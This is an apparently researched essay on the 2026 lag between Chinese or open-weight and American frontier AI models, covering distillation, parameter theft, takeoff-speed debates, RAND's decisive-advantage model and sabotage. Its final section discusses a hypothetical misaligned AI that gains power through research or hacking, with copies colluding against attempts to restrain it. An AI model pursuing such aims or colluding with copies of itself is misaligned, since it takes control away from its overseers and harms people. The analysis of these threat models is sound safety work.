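The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind when it came out in April 2026. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, in which models are the students and test tasks are the questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

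*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares each new model with the trend over time. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The estimates differed because they relied on different sets of tests. CAISI picked its tests in advance and included two that it judged no developer could have trained on. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built itself, they scored 44% and 60%.

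Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and placed its coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged it similar overall to a model from six months earlier, but only four months behind on cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting security flaws.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found a fairly short lag on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out dozens of steps. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.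 It also warned that the narrowing doesn't show whether followers will match the unusually large jumps made in April 2026 by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not matched the best American models at cyberattacks by July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, the best American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A follower that is a few months behind on average can still lack a dangerous skill.

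Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American AI developer that found it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committee concluded that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But a five-month gap is within UK AISI's range, and this one is for a single skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's broader cyber index.

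| Comparison | Measured by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, all skills | CAISI | 6 |
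| GLM-5.2, June 2026, cyber | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026, cyber | Barry | 6 to 7 |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's lag for open-weight models grew slightly while UK AISI's cyber lag shrank.

### Results from late 2026

Reports from late 2026 conflict. In October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3% on LiveBench, a set of tests (81.1 to 83.4), down from 15% earlier in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence did not convert this gap into time, and a small percentage gap can still mean many months if scores on a test have nearly stopped rising.

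In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The index had just changed its mix of tests in a way that slightly hurt the Chinese models. The article forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months.

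In the same month, an Israeli company called A Security asked seven models to find flaws it had planted in newly built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five American models, and that GLM-5.3 found 86%, level with the best American model. No model could have seen these applications in training, so the usual complaint that Chinese models have trained on the test material does not apply here. But the test had only 14 flaws per application and left out Anthropic's models, so it is weak evidence of how far Chinese models lag behind the leader.

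80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the most typical recent figure, about six and a half months across dozens of tests.

### How often the leader changes

First place changes hands often, but only between American companies. In Epoch AI's table, it changed hands four times in under four months. Google took it from OpenAI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, lost it 23 days later to GPT-5.2, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again after 14 days. The margins were often under a point, much smaller than the error in each score, so the leading companies are better described as tied for most of this period.

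A follower can also fall in the rankings without getting worse. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth two months later, because American companies had released new models.

### Published research, staff and rediscovery

Followers could once learn a great deal from the leaders' papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI described the size and training data of GPT-3 in 2020. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size, data and training methods secret. The makers of open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on an unusual set of machine-learning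 tasks. The first to match it was Llama 3 405B from Meta, a company with plenty of money and researchers.

The followers now publish more than the leaders do. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the parameters of its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. Other followers can build on that work, but the leaders can too.

Staff moves are harder to study because nobody outside a company knows what a new employee tells colleagues. Researchers in California can usually join a competitor at once, since state law voids most non-compete agreements. The closest thing to a test is Meta, which recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with unusually large pay offers in summer 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed users that April. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, about the same as Anthropic's best model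 from two months earlier. Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on computing, so the recruits alone can't explain the improvement.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, had a similar rise. It began in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, and two years later its Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's best model on Epoch's index. But Epoch's rough estimates suggest that xAI used over seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Hiring experienced people seems to let a rich company enter the race quickly, much as Samuel Slater needed Moses Brown's money and the Wilkinsons' forge.

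China has less need to recruit from abroad. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that a growing share stay there to work.

The best-known case of apparent rediscovery is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, showing that the approach worked but hiding most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, although it didn't quite match o1-preview on the tasks in the same comparison. It is unclear how much of R1 was rediscovery, because OpenAI said at the time that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on answers from OpenAI's models.

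Followers can also improve quickly once they have a good base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, to post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a huge body of text. If Z.ai is right, it improved noticeably at cyber tasks without repeating the initial training run.

### Distillation

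Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower's model learns more from answers that include the reasoning steps than from conclusions alone. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and American companies' terms of service forbid it.

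Distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model, transfers some of what the rival can't or won't write down. When the Soviet Union copied the B-29, Tupolev's engineers had three of the aircraft to measure but couldn't question anyone at Boeing. An AI company can query its rival's model millions of times. It learns what a good answer looks like, but not how the rival trained the model to give it.

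American officials made increasingly direct accusations in 2026. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, The Korea Times reports. The House committee wrote in November that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to extract them. It also found that some American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

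Specific cases of distillation are less certain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. The article suggests that this could explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyber exploits. That would make sense if Anthropic's model refused to answer dangerous questions, since Kimi K3 couldn't have learned from answers it never received. But Moonshot may instead have trained its model less on such tasks.

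Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Graphistry, who suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, so Z.ai would have had to distill it quickly. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

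No one has published a comparison of two otherwise identical models, one trained with a rival's answers and one without, so it is still unclear how much distillation matters. It is unlikely to fully explain how followers catch up, because a follower still needs a base model good enough to learn from the answers. Several Chinese companies have built such a model with much less computing power than their American rivals.

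A company that relied entirely on distillation would always be behind, because distillation can't begin until the stronger model is available to query. In the formula for commercial imitation, it makes *r* (the copying time as a share of the inventor's) much smaller but can't move the start date *s* earlier than the leader's release.

American companies are now trying to make distillation harder. In October Anthropic described stronger defences, and leading companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to these measures, because the United States was also closing loopholes that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it could get fewer of these chips.

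### Theft of parameters

A model's parameters are a set of files, so someone who stole them would have the complete model. A thief with suitable chips could run it immediately, whereas someone copying a machine usually has to work out how to make its parts. The files do not include the training data, the training code or the record of failed experiments, so the thief could adapt the model and distil it without limits but would not know how to make its successor.

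No leading company has publicly confirmed that a rival stole the parameters of its best closed model, but smaller leaks have occurred. In March 2023, copies of Meta's first Llama model spread online shortly after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and data centres, information that a model's parameters do not contain.

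The published lags don't rule out theft. A government that had stolen a leading model could use it privately, for hacking or research, while its country's public models stayed six months behind.

### What the scores may hide

The leaders did not make all their best models generally available in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Comparisons of public models leave out these restricted models.

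CAISI tested Mythos Preview, so its figures show how much counting a restricted model can change the measured lead. On ExploitBench, which is built on Chrome's flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Counting Mythos Preview widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 36. But GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on another cyber test, and the two were practically level on PortBench. At that point, the restricted model's advantage was large in building exploits and small in most other skills CAISI measured.

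Even a model that eventually goes on sale may have existed for months beforehand. If the gap between two public releases is *L* months, and the leader and follower held their models back for *h*₁ and *h*₂ months after finishing them, the lag between the finished models is

*L* + *h*₁ − *h*₂

If a leader tests its model for three months before release, and a follower tests a comparable model for two weeks and releases it five months after the leader, the real lag is seven and a half months. Followers are starting to delay releases as well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. The real lag can therefore be longer or shorter than the gap between releases, though leaders with more dangerous models have more reason to wait.

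Public test scores can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Epoch acknowledges this possibility, since open-weight developers may be tuning their models more aggressively to public tests. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight, which is the lag CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro with its private tests.

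Other errors can make open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose servers may be badly configured. UK AISI said it had probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try hard to get their best performance.

Computing power is the largest inequality that the scores leave out. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much as China. A company that can run 16 times as many copies of its model has an advantage over a rival whose model is equally good. This resembles the difference between adoption lag and intensity of use, since China gets each capability soon after the United States does but can use it much less.

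Cheaper models make up for some of this. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch's estimates imply that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, which CAISI judged equally capable. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and DeepSeek was working eight months later, when more efficient methods were widely known.

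### Months, or longer than it looks

The case is strong that leads in AI last only months, if a lead is measured by how long rivals take to match what the leader sells today. No 2026 estimate puts the best Chinese models more than about nine months behind, even though China has far fewer chips. By comparison, jet engines took China more than twenty years, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is still four to six years behind TSMC. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese equivalent of Mythos within months. AI models can spread in ways that aircraft and chip factories cannot, because their files can be copied and rivals can learn from their answers.

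There is also a strong case that the leader is further ahead than it looks. The lag is closer to eight months than four on tests that developers can't train on, and longer still if the leader keeps finished models to itself. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up. Followers do catch up with each model, but by then the leader has a better one. If the leader's newest model gives it a decisive ability, such as breaking into systems no one else can, a rival gaining the same ability a year later may not matter much.

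Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. The published estimates of the American lead range from four to nine months.

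## Whether a lead shrinks or grows as progress speeds up

Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by about four to nine months in 2026, and published estimates show no clear trend in the gap. That could change if AI systems took over much of the work of building their successors. Nick Bostrom thought a project with a small lead might then pull far ahead of everyone else. His critics expect rivals to speed up as well. The outcome depends largely on how much of the progress happens inside the leading project, where rivals can't use it.

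### Bostrom's front-runner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. His answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to KatjaGrace's summary, he judged from past technology races that a leading project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader finishes about 25 weeks before the runner-up starts. If it lasts thirty years, the runner-up has decades to copy the leader, spy on it and hire its staff.

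A project that has already started its own takeoff can still lose to one slightly ahead of it. If ability rises slowly at first and then very steeply, the trailing project may be far weaker on the day the leader reaches superintelligence.

Bostrom expects the steep part to begin at what he calls the crossover, when the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. KatjaGrace points out that before the crossover, most of the AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. So a leader that hasn't reached the crossover has no obvious way to pull away from its rivals.

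Bostrom also thought copying might be too slow to help, since even a group that closely monitored its rival might need months to change its approach. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, the commenter Larks took this monitoring to include access to the rival's code, and asked why the group couldn't just run it. DanielFilan replied that the group might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might suit different hardware. For today's models, Larks seems closer to the truth, since a thief could run stolen parameters immediately.

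### Progress spread over many projects

The economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to improve suddenly. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual progress, like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent things over decades and each invention helps others make the next. On this view, a project could pull away only if it found something very powerful that nobody else had.

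Hanson doubted that such finds are common. In a passage KatjaGrace quotes, he says that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. But that experience ended in the 1990s, and the transformer arguably did make a huge difference in 2017. Google published it, though, so all its rivals could use it too.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quantified the objection in a guest section of the same post. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would bring it to only $10 trillion, a modest fraction of world output. A commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that a project might need to beat only the world's militaries. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the project smaller than those militaries.

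The leading AI companies have much larger budgets now. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $50 billion a year would still need a 200-fold increase, and its rivals have larger budgets too.

Christiano allowed one exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90% as the resources it already held rose in value. This would have to come as a surprise, because investors and governments who expected it would buy or build the same resources first.

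### A model of hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's view but tried to show that one project could still win. He assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that a single project could take over the world at 30% or more.

He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would have beaten the world's combined armies of 1910. If events move 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as thirty years was then. Leads of that length are common in technology today.

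He then built a small model to study whether a project could keep such a lead. Each project discovers ideas, decides whether to publish or hoard them, and can use every public idea plus its own private ones. The project with the most hoarded ideas therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the leading project's advantage in ideas grows, although it never innovates faster than the rest of the world combined.

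Kokotajlo gave two reasons why a project might hoard its advances successfully. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which he didn't expect to speed up tenfold. Investors had also shown that they would fund AI companies through years of losses, so the leader wouldn't have to sell its best work early. Rivals might respond by forming a coalition and sharing everything with each other but not with the leader. He thought that would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

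A few months later he found a mistake in the argument, which he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in years. If the leader has 90 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 30 ideas a year, the follower needs three years to reach the leader's current position. If progress speeds up and the follower gains 300 ideas a year, it needs only 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need a lead of 900 ideas.

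Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard everything to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the time between them becomes much shorter.

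### Why the leader's share matters

A simple extension of the model shows the effect of the share of ideas that the leader discovers and keeps in-house. Suppose the leader's rate of discovery rises tenfold every five years. It keeps a fraction *s* of the new ideas it uses secret, the rest are public, and the follower discovers nothing itself. The table shows what happens to a three-year lead.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that it hoards | Lead after five years | Size of the hoard compared with the start |
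|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 years | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 1.1 years | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 4 times |
| 75% | 3 years | 10 times |
| 90% | 4.9 years | 28 times |

The starting lead matters less and less over time. In the long run the lead settles at

ln(1/(1 − *s*))/*g* years

where *g* is the yearly growth rate of discovery, about 0.46 here. A leader that hoards 10% of its ideas ends up with a lead of under three months, however far ahead it began. A project has to make and keep about three quarters of its own progress to hold three years. If the follower also has private ideas, as real followers do, the leader needs still more.

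Kokotajlo thinks a smaller share could be enough to win. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage, since a lead of a few months might matter a great deal by then. When a reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he answered "maybe" and admitted that his model was a bit rough. The choice of measure changes the conclusion. In the 10% case above, the hoard grows by a third, but the lead in years falls by three quarters, and the leader goes from having four times as many ideas as the follower to 1.4 times as many.

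Nobody outside the companies knows the value of *s* for AI today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published much less about their best models since 2023, which should raise *s*. Staff moving between companies, distillation and papers from open-weight developers lower it. If a leader's private AI systems did most of its research, *s* could rise quickly.

### Whether AI speeds up its developers' research

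Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in AI development. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

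These are a company's figures about its own product, and Anthropic used its own models to make the 26% estimate. The figures also don't measure how much faster research goes. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, a model that programs instantly can at most double the researcher's speed, because the other half takes as long as before. Researchers also have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

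People are poor judges of such gains. In a 2025 trial by METR, which tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to run controlled tests of the newer claims.

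A lead also doesn't necessarily grow when AI speeds up research, because followers use AI too. Suppose the leader's newest model doubles the speed of its research, and the follower's model, which matches what the leader had six months earlier, makes the follower's research 1.8 times as fast. The leader then does research only 11% faster than the follower. The difference would be larger if the leader kept a much stronger model for internal use. If AI-driven research were already widening leads, the measured lags should have grown. They haven't clearly done so, but they leave out unreleased models.

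### RAND's three gaps

A lead in AI might also reinforce itself through the economy, even if AI does no research. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two blocs that have AI able to do any job a person can. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening by itself, where nothing the follower can realistically do restores the balance in time to matter.

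He tracks three gaps between leader and follower. The quality gap *x* measures how good each bloc's technology is, the deployment gap *z* how widely it uses AI in its economy, and the hardware gap *h* how much computing capacity it has to run AI on. All three are logarithms, so a gap of 0.5 means that the leader is about 1.65 times as far along. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

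d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *bz* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = *μy* + *ch*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* describe how each gap changes on its own. They are negative if imitation and catch-up investment close the gap. Sytsma allows *a* to be positive, meaning that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. *β* is how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and *ρ* is how much better AI encourages wider use. The *τ* term slows deployment once it outgrows the available hardware. *μ* is how much the income gap *y* adds to hardware spending. If capital adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, *y* is simply *x* + *z*.

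When hardware is plentiful and *a* and *b* are both negative, the lead grows by itself if

*βρ* > *ab*

The left side measures how strongly quality and deployment reinforce each other, and the right side measures how strong the forces closing the two gaps are. Sytsma's appendix shows that slow investment delays the effect on incomes but can't prevent it.

For example, suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.14, so that each gap alone would halve about every five years, and both gaps start at 0.5. With *β* and *ρ* at 0.2, the quality gap at first loses 0.07 a year to imitation but gains 0.10 from the leader's wider deployment. The deployment gap also loses 0.07 and gains 0.10 from the leader's higher quality, so both gaps grow by 6% a year. With *β* and *ρ* at 0.1, each gap loses more than it gains, so both shrink. The table shows how many times better the leader is on each measure.

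| *β* and *ρ* | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

In the last row, the leader's income per head after twenty years is about 28 times the follower's, because the two advantages multiply. Whether a lead fades or grows depends on small differences in two numbers that nobody has measured.

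A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily protect the follower. When hardware limits deployment, the lead grows by itself if

*βμ* > *a*(*c* + *μ*)

so the loop runs from income to hardware, from hardware to experience with AI, and from experience to better AI. With *a* at −0.14, *c* at −0.2 and *μ* at 0.05, this happens when *β* exceeds 0.42. China's shortage of advanced chips would matter in this way, because the richer bloc can pay for more hardware each year.

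### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gaps closed in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% they were growing, though the leader's income averaged about 1.3 times the follower's after twenty years. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within twenty years. That share varied from 39% to 62%, and was higher with longer head starts and faster investment.

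These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. He drew *a* uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight runs had self-reinforcing AI research built in. Those runs made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, 82 (about 5%) reached that gap, 80 of them mainly by reinvesting income in hardware.

The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma took a 2025 estimate that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast, chose a factor of four, and assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy. The hardest thing to know is how much rivals can copy, and he assumed that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after they have copied what they can. If only a twentieth stayed, the same calculation would give about 0.1.

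In the model, a gap also never becomes easier to close. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, a gap that grows without limit in the model might instead settle at a very large size. His two blocs have no allies and no third countries to trade with, and their AI always does what its operators intend. He says his results describe the structure of the competition and are not a forecast.

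He also tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by intervening once the leader was five times as rich. The intervention slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware. Without self-reinforcing research, a strong version prevented the gap in 93% of cases and a weak version in 30%. With self-reinforcing research, even the strong version worked in only 12% of cases. In a summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma concludes that weak early action beats strong late action. That fits the self-reinforcing cases, but in the others strength mattered at least as much as timing, since a strong intervention worked about as well over a range of early starting points.

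It is also unclear how a follower would restrict the leader's access to chips, as it does in the model. In reality, the United States leads and restricts China's access.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson (2025), in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, argues that a country could come to dominate by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. Under ordinary growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots can do all the work, including making more AI and robots, growth might instead speed up as an economy gets larger. A country with a slightly larger economy would then grow slightly faster.

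Suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, and the follower is always one year behind on the same path. The leader's output might be 100/(10 − *t*) after *t* years, and the follower's 100/(11 − *t*). Although the lag stays at one year, the leader's output is 10% higher than the follower's at the start, 20% higher after five years, twice as large after nine years and 13 times as large after nine years and eleven months.

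No real economy could follow that path to the end, because it would need infinite output after ten years. Limits on energy, minerals and land would slow the leader at some point, and the follower would then close the gap. How far apart they get depends on how late those limits arrive. The example also assumes that nothing leaks. If the follower could buy the leader's robots or copy its factories, its lag would shrink, as the lags in most civilian technologies have. A leader set on outgrowing the world would have to give up much of its export income to prevent that.

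### Guarding a lead

If a lead of a few months could become decisive, the leader has a strong reason to protect it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated research to compress years of progress into a very short time, so that even a lead of months could decide a war. He argued that American laboratories protected their research secrets so badly that they were effectively giving them to China. He also wanted a comfortable lead so that the United States could slow down at dangerous moments to make its systems safe.

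In the hoarding model, tighter security raises the share of ideas that stay private. It doesn't stop rivals from finding ideas themselves, and Aschenbrenner's critics think rivals can find most of them that way. Secrecy also means that researchers in closed projects learn less from each other.

Kokotajlo now favours nearly the opposite policy. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He would rather spend about a decade on slower, openly reported development and spread AI widely, partly to avoid concentrating power. His plan would deliberately shorten the leader's lead by making more private ideas public.

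### Sabotage instead of copying

Besides copying the leader, a rival can try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state would do this if it feared losing permanently. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, move on to physical attacks on data centres or power plants. Because every state could expect such attacks, none could safely race for dominance.

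Sabotage shortens a lead by slowing the leader, whereas copying speeds up the follower. If a leader six months ahead loses three months to a ruined training run, its lead halves, even though its rival has learned nothing. Sabotage could therefore work even when the leader shares nothing and the follower lacks the skills to copy. In the 2014 discussion, Christiano similarly thought it more likely that governments would seize a dominant company's assets by force than that the company would take over the world. Another commenter, Liso, mentioned Operation Opera, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

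A data centre is a worse target than that reactor in some respects. Iraq had one large reactor under construction, while a leading AI company can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its models. A rival also has to know when to act. American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, and satellites can see far less of a secret software improvement than of a nuclear plant. A government might notice a takeoff too late if the steep part lasted only weeks. If it lasted years, copying the leader might be enough, without the risk of war.

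Striking early also means attacking a nuclear-armed state on uncertain evidence. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme during the American monopoly, when the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state that expected Sytsma's 100-fold gap might take a risk that American leaders refused in 1948, but only if it were convinced that the lead would grow.

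## When the holder of the advantage is an AI system

So far, countries, companies and laboratories have held every lead, and whoever copied their technology could use the copy as they liked. That may not be true if the advantage belongs to a "misaligned" AI system, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. If such a system became much better than people at research or hacking and used that ability to gain power, even its developer would be a rival trying to catch up.

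### Copying an AI and copying its aims

People could try to copy the AI model itself, the methods its developer used to train it, or the technologies it invents.

An AI model is easy to copy, since its developer or a thief only has to copy files. But the parameters that give a model its skills also give it whatever aims it has, so a copy has the same aims as the original. Tupolev's copies of the B-29, by contrast, served the Soviet air force. If a company ran a second copy of a misaligned model to restrain the first, the second might help the first instead.

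Copies of the same AI model might not all cooperate. If the model's goal is about the world, such as building as many factories as possible, every copy has the same goal, but if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, two copies could compete for one server. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several others, the copies share a memory and a goal, but a critique called *LessDoom* questions whether they would be so uniform. KatjaGrace points out that the copies of one model could together outperform all of humanity without dominating it, if many different people and companies controlled them.

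A rival that learns the training methods can train its own model. The model's aims come from a separate training run, so they probably won't match the misaligned AI's, even if they also differ from what the rival wanted. The rival could use its model to check the misaligned AI's work or design defences against it. But a rival that copies the methods too closely could produce a model with similar faults.

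Inventions have no aims, so people who copied an AI's new weapon or battery could use it as freely as the Soviet Union used the American bomb design. They would have the usual trouble building factories and acquiring tacit knowledge, but that knowledge would now be inside the AI, and nobody could hire the AI away as Moses Brown hired Samuel Slater.

### Why people might keep up

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) collects objections to the idea that AI threatens human survival. It argues that people owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation, not to individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. On this view, an AI somewhat cleverer than any person would get a larger share of existing technology, but not much better technology. The Manhattan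 Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, working on it.

An AI's discoveries might also spread through ordinary trade. Christiano wrote in the reading group that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. In a war, allies share their technology until at most a handful of blocs are competing. Grace expects companies to sell most of the work their AI systems do. The payments would go to the owners, so the AI wouldn't build up a private fortune or stock of knowledge.

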